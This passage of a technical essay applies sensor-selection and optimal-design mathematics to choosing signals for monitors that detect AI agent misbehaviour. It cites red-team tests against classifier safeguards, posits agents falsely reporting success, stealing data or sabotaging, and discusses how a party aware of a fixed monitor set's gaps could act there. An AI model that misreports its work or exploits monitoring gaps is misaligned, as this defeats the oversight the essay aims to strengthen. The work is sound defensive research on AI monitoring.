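Zhang, Tang and Tang tighten the bound by taking account of the fact that the budget can't be spent twice. To make room for new signals, the operator would have to drop old ones. For a chosen set $S$, they calculate

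$$\max_{0\le x_i\le 1}\ \sum_{i\notin S} g_i\,x_i - \sum_{i\in S} h_i\,(1-x_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i c(i)\,x_i \le B,$$

where $x_i$ is the fraction of signal $i$ that the operator keeps or buys. The number $g_i$ is what an unchosen signal would add to $S$. The number $h_i$ is what a chosen signal would add if all the other candidates were already in place. Since that is the smallest gain the signal can ever have, dropping it loses at least that much. Adding the maximum to $f(S)$ gives an upper limit on the optimum.

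The calculation needs only a sorted list. For the five signals at a budget of 8, the figures per unit of cost are 0.043 for B, 0.040 for A, 0.0176 for D, 0.0165 for C and 0.012 for E. Filling the 8 units from the top keeps B and A, buys D, and drops C and E. The change is

$$0.106 - 0.066 - 0.024 \approx 0.015,$$

so the optimum is at most 0.852, and the chosen set has at least 98% of it.

The same bound would have cast doubt on the poor choice at a budget of 7. B, A and E have a value of 0.652, and the bound calculated from them limits the optimum to 0.850, so they are guaranteed to reach only 77% of the optimum. That gives the operator a reason to look for a better set, though it doesn't prove that one exists. After Greedy⁺ finds A, B and C, the bound calculated from that set is 0.836, and the guarantee rises to 94%. That set is optimal, so the remaining 6% gap exists only because the bound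 is higher than the true optimum.

An operator can apply these bounds to any set, including one that engineers picked by hand. The bounds depend on $f$ being monotone and submodular, and they certify only how well the set maximises $f$. If the detection rates are wrong, a set certified to reach 98% of the maximum can still be a poor choice.

### A test on temperature and rain sensors

The best-tested precedent for choosing signals this way is *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes* (Krause, Singh and Guestrin, 2008). The first data set came from 46 temperature sensors in a research laboratory in Berkeley, which took readings every 30 seconds. Krause and colleagues used three days of readings to choose locations and the next two days for testing. The second data set held daily rainfall for 167 regions of Washington and Oregon from 1949 to 1994. They used the first two thirds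 to choose locations and the rest for testing.

The aim was to place a few sensors and predict the readings everywhere else. Krause and colleagues modelled the readings as a Gaussian process, in which the values at any group of locations follow a joint normal distribution. They chose the set $S$ that maximised the mutual information between the chosen locations and all the others,

$$f(S) = I(X_S; X_{V\setminus S}).$$

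This function is submodular but not monotone. It rises at first and later falls, reaching zero when every location has a sensor, because no locations are left to predict. Krause and colleagues prove that the 63% guarantee still holds, apart from a small error term, if there are many more possible locations than sensors.

In practice, greedy selection did much better than 63%. On a subset of 16 temperature locations, small enough that the true optimum could be found, the greedy sets of one to five sensors were always within 5% of it. On a larger problem, the best of 100 random placements was worse than the greedy one. To choose 50 rain locations, lazy evaluation needed 1,172 calculations of mutual information instead of 7,125, and took 8.7 seconds instead of 41.3.

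A high value of $f$ is useful only if it leads to good predictions, and Krause and colleagues tested the predictions separately. In almost all cases, sensors chosen by mutual information predicted the held-out readings better than sensors chosen by entropy, which tended to lie along the edges of the area. The mutual-information sensors also usually did better than sensors chosen by three criteria from optimal design, although one of those criteria was slightly ahead on a subset of 111 rain locations.

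The results depended heavily on the quality of the statistical model. A simple model assumes that the correlation between two places depends only on the distance between them, while a more flexible one also lets it vary across the area. In the laboratory, the flexible model fitted to data from 10 sensors did about as well as the simple one fitted to data from 40. For rain, the flexible model fitted to data from 20 regions beat the simple one fitted to data from 160. An operator of an AI monitor might gain more from measuring the overlaps between signals properly than from searching harder for the best set, though nobody appears to have tested this on AI systems.

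Detecting misbehaviour also differs from predicting rain in its target. Krause and colleagues wanted to predict many readings of the same type as those they observed, whereas an operator wants to know one hidden fact about each case. They show that information about a chosen target, which $f_{\text{info}}$ measures, need not be submodular. Their guarantee therefore doesn't apply to $f_{\text{info}}$, although the general guarantees do apply to weighted detection.

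One of their results applies to any submodular value function and is useful for systems whose logs sometimes go down. If each chosen signal is available with probability at least $\rho$, the expected value of the available signals is at least $\rho$ times the value of the full set, even if failures tend to coincide. A set of signals that are each available 95% of the time therefore keeps at least 95% of its calculated value on average.

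Krause and colleagues also tried improving finished placements by swapping a chosen location for an unchosen one whenever that raised the mutual information. Random placements improved this way usually did about as well as greedy ones, and for sets of 12 sensors the best of 100 improved random placements did better. Trying swaps is a quick way to check any finished set of signals. At a budget of 7, replacing the network rule with the action reader turns the greedy choice of B, A and E into the optimal set.

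## When signals work only together, or the estimates are wrong

The 63% guarantee for greedy selection requires diminishing returns and correct values of $f$. Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, use two fair coins to show how diminishing returns can fail. The target $Y$ is whether the coins disagree. After seeing one coin, an observer still gives disagreement a chance of one half, but both coins together settle the question:

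$$I(Y;X_1)=I(Y;X_2)=0, \qquad I(Y;X_1,X_2)=1 \text{ bit}.$$

Some misbehaviour has nearly this structure. Suppose the agent repairing the backup reports either success or failure, the system log shows which one occurred, and misbehaviour means a false report. If half the repairs work and the reports are no better than coin tosses, neither the report nor the log alone helps to find the false reports. Greedy selection assigns each a gain of zero, so it prefers any signal that provides 0.01 bits. An operator who can monitor two signals could end up with 0.02 bits instead of 1, and with weaker alternatives the ratio could be arbitrarily close to zero.

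The certificates for a finished set also fail, because the report and the log would each add nothing to the upper limit on the optimum. The calculation could therefore certify a nearly worthless set as optimal.

### Reading prompts and outputs together

The closest real-world parallel comes from Anthropic's safeguards to stop its models from helping people make weapons. An earlier system used one classifier for prompts and another for outputs, while its successor classifies each output together with its prompt. Cunningham and colleagues had human testers attack both systems. They counted a serious failure when one method of attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. The earlier system had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries, and the newer one had 2 in 226,000, about half the rate.

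These counts are small. If both systems had the same failure rate per query, the newer one would still have had two or fewer of the 15 failures about a quarter of the time. The newer classifier also used a larger model to read outputs, used about 50% more compute, and guarded Claude Opus 4 instead of Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that changing the guarded model mattered much. A later version that also judged outputs together with their prompts had five serious failures in 569,000 queries, a similar rate, though the test questions and the testers' rewards had changed.

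Both systems read prompts and outputs, but only one used a single monitor to read the two together. A list of signals wouldn't show this difference. An operator who gives each signal its own monitor will never measure how much the combination helps.

The simplest remedy is to treat the pair as a single candidate, with the cost of one monitor that reads both signals. Building a monitor for every pair on a long list is probably impractical, but the operator can start with pairs in which one signal helps interpret the other, such as an agent's report and the system log, or the agent's written reasoning and its actions.

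*Batch greedy maximization of non-submodular functions* (Jagalur-Mohan and Marzouk, 2020) describes an older method that automates this by adding the best group of $q$ signals at each step. It has a better guarantee than adding one signal at a time, but it needs many more evaluations. The paper's own method also adds signals in groups, but it saves computation by scoring each group as the sum of its members' separate gains. It would therefore still give the two coins a score of zero.

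Swapping signals after selection is a weaker remedy. If the set contains the system log, replacing a weak signal with the agent's report reveals the full value of the pair. If the set contains neither, replacing a weak signal with just one of them makes the set worse, so the operator has to try swapping two signals at once.

### When mutual information has diminishing returns

Krause and Guestrin prove that mutual information is submodular when the signals are independent given the target. This means that once an observer knows whether a case is misbehaviour, one signal doesn't help to predict another. The gain from adding signal $s$ to the set $S$ is then

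$$I(Y;X_s\mid X_S) = H(X_s\mid X_S) - H(X_s\mid Y).$$

As $S$ grows, the first term never rises, and the second stays the same. The coins break the condition because anyone who knows that they disagree can work out one from the other. Jagalur-Mohan and Marzouk stress that the result holds for any probability distribution, not only the normal distribution. Williams and colleagues use the same condition for a harder problem, in which the operator must choose from a separate list at each stage without planning ahead. Greedy selection then obtains at least half as much information as the best choices fixed in advance.

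The condition probably often fails for AI signals. Two probes on one model may share errors, and even monitors with unrelated errors may both respond more strongly to data theft than to deception. A finer target, such as the kind of misbehaviour together with the type of task, could bring the signals closer to independence. But the operator would then spend some of the budget on information about the type of task, which may not matter.

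Greedy selection can work well without the guarantee. Krause and Guestrin first modelled a laboratory's temperature sensors as independent given the average temperatures of overlapping areas. They then added direct links between neighbouring sensors, which broke the condition required for the guarantee. Sensors chosen greedily with the second model still predicted the area averages with an error below 20%, which the first model had not achieved.

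### How far a function is from submodular

Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, measure the departure from diminishing returns with the submodularity ratio. Let $U$ be the set that greedy selection ends with and $k$ the number of signals in it. The ratio is

$$\gamma = \min_{L\subseteq U,\ |S|\le k,\ S\cap L=\varnothing} \frac{\sum_{s\in S}\big[f(L\cup\{s\})-f(L)\big]}{f(L\cup S)-f(L)}.$$

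The numerator is the sum of what each signal in $S$ would contribute if added alone to a set $L$, and the denominator is what they contribute when added together. Under this definition, a submodular function has a ratio of 1, and the two coins have a ratio of 0.

The proof of the 63% guarantee needs only one change. Each greedy step now closes at least $\gamma/k$ of the remaining gap, instead of $1/k$, so the greedy set has at least

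$$1-\Big(1-\frac{\gamma}{k}\Big)^k \ \ge\ 1-e^{-\gamma}$$

of the best value. That is 55% for a ratio of 0.8, 39% for 0.5 and 18% for 0.2.

Das and Kempe use $R^2$, the share of a quantity's variance that a linear formula can explain. Suppose an operator wants to predict each case's risk from the scores of two text monitors. Both scores rise with risk, but a longer trace raises one score and lowers the other by the same amount. Each score alone explains 25% of the variance in risk. Adding them cancels the effect of length, so their sum explains 100%. With only these two signals, $\gamma = (25+25)/100 = 0.5$, and the guarantee is 39%.

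Suppose the operator could also monitor a probe that explains 30% alone and whose errors are unrelated to length. With room for two signals, greedy selection picks the probe first. Either text score then adds about 13 percentage points, for a total of 43%, while the two text scores together would have explained 100%. The ratio is lowest just after the first pick, when each text score would add about 13 points alone and the two would add 70 together. This gives $\gamma \approx 0.38$, which guarantees that greedy selection explains at least about 31%, less than the 43% it reaches here.

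Calculating $\gamma$ exactly means checking a huge number of sets. For $R^2$, Das and Kempe prove that $\gamma$ is at least the smallest eigenvalue of the signals' correlation matrix. For two signals with correlation $r$, that eigenvalue is $1-|r|$, which gives the correct 0.5 for the two text scores. But the bound can be far too low when signals are redundant. If two neighbouring layers are equally predictive and have a correlation of 0.98, the eigenvalue is 0.02, while $\gamma$ is 1. Das and Kempe also found that $\gamma$ was much higher than the eigenvalue bounds in real data sets. Signals that duplicate each other are therefore much less of a problem for greedy selection than signals that correct each other.

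### Why recall has no such guarantee

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate does not always have diminishing returns, even when the signals are independent given the target. Suppose two monitors each fire on all misbehaviour and on 10% of harmless cases, with independent false alarms, and the operator can accept a false-positive rate of 1%. With one monitor, the operator has to ignore nine in ten alarms at random, which reduces recall to 10%. With two, the operator can count only cases where both fire, which include 1% of harmless cases and all misbehaviour, so recall is 100%.

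Flagging 1% of cases at random would catch 1% of misbehaviour without any signals. Each monitor alone therefore gains 9 points, and the two together gain 99. The ratio of the summed separate gains to the joint gain is 18/99, or about 0.18. If each monitor has a false-positive rate of $p$ and the limit is $p^2$, the ratio is $2p/(1+p)$, which approaches zero as $p$ shrinks. The ratio may still be good in a particular problem, but no positive $\gamma$ holds for all problems.

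Weighted detection avoids this difficulty because its thresholds are fixed, but it leaves out rules that require two signals to agree. The operator can add such a rule to the list as a separate candidate, with its own detection and false-alarm rates.

Engineers face a similar problem with prediction error when they choose sensors to track a changing system from noisy measurements. Neither the mean-square error nor the worst-case error has diminishing returns, so engineers often optimise a related measure that does, the volume of the region of uncertainty. In *Approximate Supermodularity of Kalman Filter Sensor Selection*, Chamon, Pappas and Ribeiro (2019) warn that this can be a poor substitute and prove guarantees for the two errors themselves. These guarantees approach 63% when the measurements are much noisier than the system's own random changes. The proofs use the mathematics of that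 tracking problem, and nobody appears to have proved a comparable result for recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

### Choosing from too few labelled cases

So far the operator has known $f$ exactly. In practice, the operator has to estimate it from labelled cases, and Krause and Guestrin show how the errors carry over. If every estimated gain is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, greedy selection of $k$ signals still reaches at least

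$$\Big(1-\frac1e\Big)f(S^*) - 2k\varepsilon,$$

where $S^*$ is the best set. The operator may overrate one signal by $\varepsilon$ and underrate a better one by $\varepsilon$, so each of the $k$ steps can lose up to $2\varepsilon$. If the best five signals catch 90% of misbehaviour and every gain is accurate to 2 percentage points, the guarantee falls from 57% to 37%.

Even that accuracy takes a lot of data. Hoeffding's inequality, which Krause and Guestrin also use, gives the number of cases needed to estimate one gain within $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$:

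$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Estimating one gain to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 4,600 harmful cases. To estimate all 420 gains this accurately when choosing five of 86 candidates, the operator would need about 12,200 new cases in each of the five rounds. With the 38 unsafe cases in Gao's AgentDojo test, the same formula allows an error of 22 points per gain, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

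These figures are worst cases. When Krause and Guestrin increased the number of samples in their temperature experiment, the chosen sensors did not become noticeably more informative, and they concluded that the bounds are very loose in practice. However, they drew their samples from a statistical model and could generate as many as they wanted, which an operator with 38 incidents can't do.

Errors average out only if the operator scores a set on new cases each time. *Submodular Optimization under Noise* (2016) distinguishes noise that changes with each evaluation of a set from noise that stays the same. Averaging a modest number of repeated evaluations nearly eliminates changing noise, but rescoring a set on the same labelled cases repeats the same error. If the errors can follow any pattern, even a small fixed percentage error in $f$ can make the guarantee shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$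 for $n$ candidates.

Persistent errors do less damage if they are random. *A Unified Approach to Submodular Maximization Under Noise* (Bhawalkar, Cai and Feng, 2025) recovers the 63% guarantee in that case, even with additional rules such as choosing at most one signal from each group. In this line of work, each set gets a separate random error. Errors from a small collection of incidents aren't separate, because one unusual incident affects the estimates for many overlapping sets.

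Greedy selection also tends to pick signals that did well by chance. Suppose 80 layers all have a true recall of 60%, and the operator tests each on 40 harmful cases. If the layers' errors were independent, the best layer would appear to have a recall of about 78%. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the overestimate would be smaller in practice, but each further round of selection is another chance to pick a signal that was merely lucky. The operator should therefore test the finished set on cases that weren't used to choose it.

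A shorter list of candidates helps too. *Maximization of Approximately Submodular Functions* (2024) gives a number of samples sufficient for greedy selection to keep a constant guarantee. With $n$ candidates, that number grows as $n^2\log n$, so doubling the list more than quadruples that number. Removing candidates that are unlikely to be useful is therefore worthwhile even if testing them takes almost no compute.

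An operator might have only a record of which sets of signals past monitors read and how much each set caught. *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* (2015) proves that such records can be inadequate for choosing a good set, even for coverage functions, the simplest submodular functions used here. From a reasonable number of examples, an algorithm can learn to predict the value of most sets like those in the record. But no algorithm can guarantee finding a set with any fixed share of the best possible value from those examples, because the best set may look nothing like the recorded ones. The operator can avoid this problem by saving every candidate signal for a modest collection of labelled cases, then scoring any set directly on those cases.

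### Choosing for the worst kind of misbehaviour

A set with high average recall can still miss one kind of misbehaviour almost completely. An operator who can't accept that might maximise the recall of the worst-covered kind:

$$\max_S\ \min_j\ f_j(S),$$

where $f_j(S)$ is the share of kind $j$ that the set catches. Even if every $f_j$ is submodular, their minimum generally isn't.

*Robust Submodular Observation Selection* (Krause, McMahan and colleagues, 2008) studies this problem, and a shorter version, *Selecting Observations against Adversarial Objectives*, gives an example that is easy to adapt to monitoring. Suppose a network monitor catches all data theft but no sabotage, a file monitor catches all sabotage but no data theft, and two general monitors each catch a separate 1% of both. The operator can afford two monitors and wants to maximize the lower of the two detection rates. Either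 specialized monitor alone leaves that rate at zero, so greedy selection picks a general monitor first. It then picks the other general monitor, because adding a specialized one would leave the lower rate at 1%. The result is 2% of each threat, although the two specialized monitors together would have caught everything. As the general monitors get weaker, the ratio between these results worsens without limit.

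No efficient algorithm can repair this within the same budget. Unless P = NP, none can guarantee even a tiny fixed fraction of the best worst-case value. The SATURATE algorithm therefore allows the operator to exceed the budget:

1. Guess a level $c$ that every kind should reach.
2. Cap each $f_j$ at $c$, so that catching more of a well-covered kind earns nothing.
3. Add signals greedily to raise the average of the capped values until every kind reaches $c$.
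4. If the set fits the enlarged budget, try a higher $c$. If it doesn't, try a lower one.

In the example with $c = 100\%$, the network monitor raises the average from 0 to 50%, while a general monitor raises it by 1 point. SATURATE picks both specialists. The method works because the average of capped submodular functions is submodular. With unequal costs, the operator divides each gain by the signal's cost.

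SATURATE finds a set whose worst-covered kind does at least as well as in the best set of $k$ signals, using at most $\alpha k$ signals. If $f_j$ counts the test cases caught, then

$$\alpha = 1 + \ln\Big(\max_s \sum_j f_j(\{s\})\Big).$$

The sum is the number of cases one signal catches across all kinds. If the strongest signal catches 150 test cases, $\alpha$ is about 6, so matching the best five signals could take up to 30 signals. Under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a substantially smaller factor.

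The extra budget was unnecessary in the experiments. With $\alpha$ set to 1, SATURATE chose rain gauges among 167 locations to limit the largest uncertainty at any location. It did far better than greedy selection and about as well as a carefully tuned random search, which it beat with 30 or more gauges. Although SATURATE targeted the worst location, its average uncertainty was comparable to that of gauges chosen to minimise the average. *Sensor Placement for Outbreak Detection in Computer Security*, by the same researchers, applies SATURATE to computer viruses and allows for sensors that fail by accident or through tampering. Nobody appears to have used SATURATE to choose signals for an AI monitor.

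An operator who tries the method should first check what all the candidate signals can catch together. If they miss some kind of misbehaviour entirely, the minimum is zero for every set and the method cannot raise it. The operator can then set that kind aside until a suitable signal exists, or give a lower target to kinds that are hard to detect.

### Drawing the set at random

The worst-covered kind matters more when the observed party can respond to the monitoring, because a party that learns where the gaps in a fixed set are can act there. Suppose the operator can run either the network monitor or the file monitor on each case, but not both. Always running the same monitor leaves one kind entirely uncovered, while tossing a coin for each case gives an expected recall of 50% for both kinds.

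In general, the operator chooses a probability distribution $q$ over the sets that fit the budget:

$$\max_q\ \min_j\ \mathbb{E}_{S\sim q}\big[f_j(S)\big].$$

A fixed set is the special case where one set has probability 1, so the best distribution can't do worse on this measure. *Strategic Monitoring of Networked Systems with Heterogeneous Security Levels* (Milošević, Dahan and colleagues, 2023) describes a network with seven components and three sensor locations, where the operator has sensors for only two of the locations. Each component has a security level from 0 to 1 that represents the effort needed to attack it, and monitoring raises the level to 1. With any fixed pair of locations, at least one component stays at 0.5. Choosing the pair at random, so that each location is left out a third of the time, raises the lowest expected level to 0.83.

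The protection holds even if the other party knows the probabilities, as long as each draw stays secret until that party has acted. *A Unified Framework for Joint Sensor Placement and Scheduling for Intrusion Detection* (Bhargav, Ghasemi and Sundaram, 2026) models intrusion detection as a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The defender randomises the sensors' directions, and the intruder chooses a path. At equilibrium, the defender is guaranteed a certain average level of detection against the intruder's best response, and a less capable intruder can only improve the defender's result.

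The number of possible sets grows quickly, but the operator doesn't need to list them all. *Randomized Sensing in Adversarial Environments*, by Krause, Roper and Golovin, gives an efficient algorithm for finding nearly optimal distributions over sets when detection is submodular for each fixed scenario. Bhargav and colleagues also choose which sensors to install, valuing each set by its detection level at equilibrium. They prove that this value is close enough to submodular for greedy selection to keep a weaker guarantee of the kind $\gamma$ provides.

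Choosing signals at random can lower average recall if nobody responds to the monitoring. The average recall of a random set is a weighted average of the recalls of the fixed sets, so it can't exceed that of the best one. An operator concerned only with accidental misbehaviour, in known proportions, would therefore do at least as well with the best fixed set. Choosing signals at random is separate from sending a random share of traffic to reviewers, which an operator can do with either a fixed or a random set.

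## Using optimal design to divide measurements

To catch misbehaviour, an operator sometimes first needs a precise estimate of something else, such as the weights of a probe or a hidden level of risk that several noisy scores reflect. The operator can usually measure some things more often than others, and the statistical theory of optimal design shows how to divide a fixed number of measurements among them.

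### The information matrix

Suppose reviewers rate the risk of an agent's past traces. Handling a password adds an unknown amount $\theta_1$ to the rating, and opening an outside connection adds $\theta_2$. A trace may have the first feature, the second or both, which gives three candidate measurements, $x = (1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. The linear model is

$$y_i = x_i^\top\theta + \varepsilon_i,$$

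where $y_i$ is a rating and $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise with variance $\sigma_i^2$. If the operator gives candidate $i$ a share $w_i$ of $N$ independent ratings, the information matrix is

$$M(w) = \sum_i \frac{w_i\, x_i x_i^\top}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

If reviewers rate one kind of trace with half the noise variance, each of those ratings counts double. The least-squares estimate of $\theta$ has covariance $M(w)^{-1}/N$, so the operator wants $M(w)^{-1}$ to be small. But one matrix can be smaller than another in some directions and larger in others, so the operator needs a criterion that turns each matrix into a single number. The table gives four common criteria and the best split of the ratings under each when all the noise variances are 1.

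| Criterion | The operator minimises | Question it suits | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | $\det M^{-1}$ | How precise are all the weights together? | 33 / 33 / 33% |
| A | $\operatorname{tr} M^{-1}$ | How large is the average squared error? | 42 / 42 / 15% |
| E | $\lambda_{\max}(M^{-1})$, the largest eigenvalue | How badly known is the worst-known combination? | 50 / 50 / 0% |
| c | $c^\top M^{-1}c$ | How precise is one chosen quantity, here $\theta_1+\theta_2$? | 0 / 0 / 100% |

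The c-criterion puts every rating on traces with both features, because each of those ratings measures the sum directly. The operator then learns nothing about how the risk divides between the two features. (In this case $M$ has no ordinary inverse, and the formula uses a generalised one.)

The D-criterion is a natural default for a probe's weights. Tzoumas, Jadbabaie and Pappas (2015), in *Sensor Placement for Optimal Kalman Filtering*, relate the determinant to the volume of the region that contains the true values with a chosen probability. Changing the units of a weight doesn't change which design is D-optimal, but it can change the A- and E-optimal designs. The A-criterion makes more sense when the parts of a hidden state share a unit, and the E-criterion makes more sense when an operator can't predict which comparison an investigator will need.

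### Checking whether a split is optimal

Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the operator can check a split for D-optimality without comparing it to any other. Let

$$v_i(w) = \frac{x_i^\top M(w)^{-1}x_i}{\sigma_i^2}$$

be the variance of the prediction at candidate $i$, relative to the noise there and before dividing by $N$. With $d$ unknown weights, their equivalence theorem links three conditions, which *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) sets out in a proof about training language models on human preferences. If any one of them holds, so do the others:

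1. The split $w$ maximises $\det M(w)$.
2. It minimises the largest $v_i(w)$.
3. The largest $v_i(w)$ equals $d$.

The largest $v_i$ can't fall below $d$ because the average of the $v_i$, weighted by the shares, is always $\operatorname{tr}(M^{-1}M) = d$. Moving a little effort to candidate $i$ changes $\log\det M$ at the rate $v_i - d$, so any candidate with $v_i > d$ should get a larger share.

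For the three kinds of trace, $d = 2$. Equal thirds give

$$M = \frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

and a variance of 2 at every candidate, so the split is D-optimal. With 300 ratings, each prediction has a variance of 2/300, or a standard error of about 0.08.

If the operator instead divides the ratings evenly between the first two kinds, $M^{-1}$ is twice the identity matrix. The variance is 2 for those two kinds but 4 for the third, so the operator can increase the determinant of $M$ by moving some ratings to the third kind. However, the even split is E-optimal, so an operator who uses the E-criterion should keep it.

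The largest variance also limits how many measurements a better split could save. A split whose largest variance is $v_{\max}$ needs at most $v_{\max}/d$ times as many measurements as the best split to reach the same determinant. For the even split between two kinds, this limit is 2, while the actual ratio is 1.15.

*Optimal Experimental Design for the Polynomial Maximization Method* (2026) notes that the theorem underlies the algorithms that compute optimal designs. One of these algorithms repeatedly multiplies each share by $v_i/d$. Starting from shares of 40%, 40% and 20%, the first step gives 37.5%, 37.5% and 25%, and further steps approach equal thirds. For long lists, *Improvements on removing non-optimal support points in D-optimum design algorithms* (2007) gives a test that permanently removes candidates that can't belong to any D-optimal design, even before the algorithm has found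 one.

### From shares to a choice of signals

Shares make sense for ratings, which reviewers can repeat, but an operator either reads a layer or doesn't. Choosing $k$ signals means giving each signal a value $z_i$ of 0 or 1. Joshi and Boyd (2009), in *Sensor Selection via Convex Optimization*, allow fractions instead:

$$\max_z\ \log\det\Big(\sum_i \frac{z_i\,x_ix_i^\top}{\sigma_i^2}\Big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i z_i = k,\quad 0\le z_i\le 1.$$

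This is a convex problem, so standard software can solve it efficiently. Its optimal value is an upper limit on what any set of $k$ signals can achieve. The operator then has to round the fractions. *Strategies for Distributed Sensor Selection Using Convex Optimization* (2012) uses the simplest rounding rule, while *Sensor scheduling with time, energy and communication constraints* (2017) suggests a local search after rounding, such as trying swaps.

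Suppose the operator can measure only two of the three candidates, once each. The relaxed solution gives each candidate $z_i = 2/3$, for a determinant of 4/3. Because the fractions are equal, they give no basis for rounding to one pair over another. Every pair has a determinant of 1, so all the pairs are optimal, but none reaches the upper limit of 4/3. Joshi and Boyd do not guarantee that this gap is small, though it was in many of their numerical experiments.

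Greedy selection is the main alternative. Let $M_0$ represent what the operator knows before reading any signal, and let $M$ be the sum of $M_0$ and the information from the signals chosen so far. Adding signal $i$ raises the log-determinant by

$$\log\Big(1+\frac{x_i^\top M^{-1}x_i}{\sigma_i^2}\Big).$$

As $M$ grows, $x_i^\top M^{-1}x_i$ never increases, so the log-determinant is submodular and the 63% guarantee applies to its increase over the starting value.

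Without prior knowledge, programmers often set the starting value $M_0$ to a tiny multiple of the identity matrix, $\epsilon I$, to avoid a determinant of zero. *Greedy sensor selection for nonlinear models with performance guarantees* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this weakens the guarantee for the final log-determinant by adding a negative term, $(d\ln\epsilon)/e$. For $d = 10$ unknowns and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the guaranteed value is 25 less than 63% of the best log-determinant, which may be too low to be useful.

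An operator who needs a set number of signals from each group, such as three layers and one log, can repeatedly add the signal that most improves the criterion, choosing from any group that is not yet full. *Greedy Selection for Heterogeneous Sensors* (Majumder, Pillai and Mulleti, 2023) proves that this greedy method reaches at least half of the best possible value when the criterion is submodular. In the paper's small experiments, it reached over 99% of the best value.

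The A- and E-criteria measure mean-square and worst-case error, which generally lack diminishing returns, as in the tracking problem. For the A-criterion, Hashemi, Ghasemi and colleagues (2018), in *Randomized Greedy Sensor Selection*, give the reduction in total variance from adding signal $i$ as

$$\frac{x_i^\top M^{-2}x_i}{\sigma_i^2 + x_i^\top M^{-1}x_i}.$$

Both the numerator and the denominator change as $M$ grows, so the reduction can increase. Suppose the operator wants to estimate a trace's risk (prior variance 1) and the effect of its length on the monitor's score (prior variance 0.5). A nearly noiseless score measures the sum of the two. The score reduces the total variance by 0.83 when used alone, and by 1 when another signal has already measured the length effect.

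For the E-criterion, a signal's gain can rise from zero once another signal is added. If $M$ starts as the identity matrix, adding either $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$ alone leaves its smallest eigenvalue at 1, but adding both raises it to 2. Greedy selection scores one signal at a time, so it gives both a gain of zero. However, Hashemi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for the A-criterion when there is a limit on how much a signal's gain can grow. In simulations, their randomised greedy method matched or beat convex relaxation with much less computation.

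### Choosing layers whose errors are correlated

The information matrix adds up the signals' contributions only if their errors are independent, which is unlikely for layers of the same model. Suppose each signal in a set $S$ gives a score that equals a trace's hidden risk plus an error. If $\Sigma_S$ is the covariance matrix of the errors and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, the information about the risk is

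$$\mathbf{1}^\top\Sigma_S^{-1}\mathbf{1},$$

and the best linear estimate has a variance of one over that number.

If the errors of two neighbouring layers each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, each layer alone provides 1 unit of information, but together they provide only $2/1.9 = 1.05$. A network log with independent errors of variance 2 provides 0.5 units, so the log and one layer together provide 1.5. An operator who ignored the correlation would count the two layers as 2 units and wrongly choose them over the log and one layer.

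Under one further assumption, these figures translate into recall. Suppose that misbehaviour raises every score by 2 and that the errors follow a joint normal distribution, the same for harmful and harmless cases. At a false-positive rate of 1%, recall is then

$$\Phi\Big(2\sqrt{\mathbf{1}^\top\Sigma_S^{-1}\mathbf{1}} - 2.33\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. One layer catches 37% of misbehaviour, both layers catch 39%, and one layer with the network log catches 55%. The calculation is only as good as the normal distribution's fit to the highest-scoring 1% of harmless cases, which is often where the fit is worst.

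Correlated errors can also make a signal valuable even if it provides no information alone. Suppose the second layer's score doesn't respond to risk but has a correlation of 0.9 with the first layer's errors. Adding it to the first layer raises the information from 1 to $1/(1-0.9^2) = 5.3$, because the operator can use it to subtract most of the first layer's error. The log-determinant is therefore no longer submodular in general, so greedy selection loses its guarantee.

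The equivalence theorem also assumes independent errors. According to *Efficient Prediction Designs for Random Fields* (2013), the strict link between precise estimates and precise predictions does not hold when errors are correlated, although designs that do well on one tend to do well on the other. Convex relaxation still works in a modified form. *Sensor Selection for Estimation with Correlated Measurement Noise* (2015) combines it with random rounding and proposes a greedy method. *Practical aspects of the virtual noise convex optimum design approach* (2025) shows that a relaxation of this kind is an optimal-design problem, so optimal-design algorithms can solve it.

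Applying any of these methods to 48 layers requires an estimate of $\Sigma$, which contains 1,176 variances and covariances. A few dozen labelled cases are too few to estimate these accurately, so the operator would need a shorter list of layers or a simpler model, such as one where correlation depends on the distance between layers.

The usual layer sweep scores each layer separately, so it doesn't provide that estimate. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), for example, evaluated every fifth layer of Llama-3.3-70B and kept the five layers with the highest average AUROC for further tuning.

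### Choosing examples to label for a probe

The other natural use is to decide which cases people should label when a developer trains a probe. Here $x_i$ is the activation vector of case $i$ and $\theta$ contains the probe's weights. A probe usually gives a probability $p_i$ rather than a linear rating, and its information matrix is

$$M(w,\theta) = \sum_i w_i\,p_i(1-p_i)\,x_ix_i^\top.$$

The factor is 0.25 for a case with $p_i = 0.5$ and about 0.001 for a case with $p_i = 0.001$. If both cases had the same activations, labeling the uncertain one would provide about 250 times as much information.

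Labelling only the most uncertain cases isn't always best. Suppose the operator wants to convert a monitor's score $s$ into a probability of misbehaviour using the formula $\sigma(a+bs)$, with $a$ and $b$ unknown. The D-optimal design puts half the labels at the score where the probability is about 18% and half where it is about 82%. If all the labels went to cases at 50%, those cases would share a single score, and the operator couldn't estimate how fast the probability rises with the score.

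But to find the scores that correspond to 18% and 82%, the operator must already know $a$ and $b$. *The explicit constraint force method for optimal experimental design* (2026) calls this a fundamental tension, because an operator who knew the system's response in advance wouldn't need the experiment. Operators usually use their current best estimate, and they can make the design adaptive by updating that estimate after each batch of labels. Cui and colleagues instead look for sensors that work for every answer in a grid of possible answers. They cap the log-determinant at the required level for each answer and average the results, much as SATURATE does for different kinds of misbehaviour.

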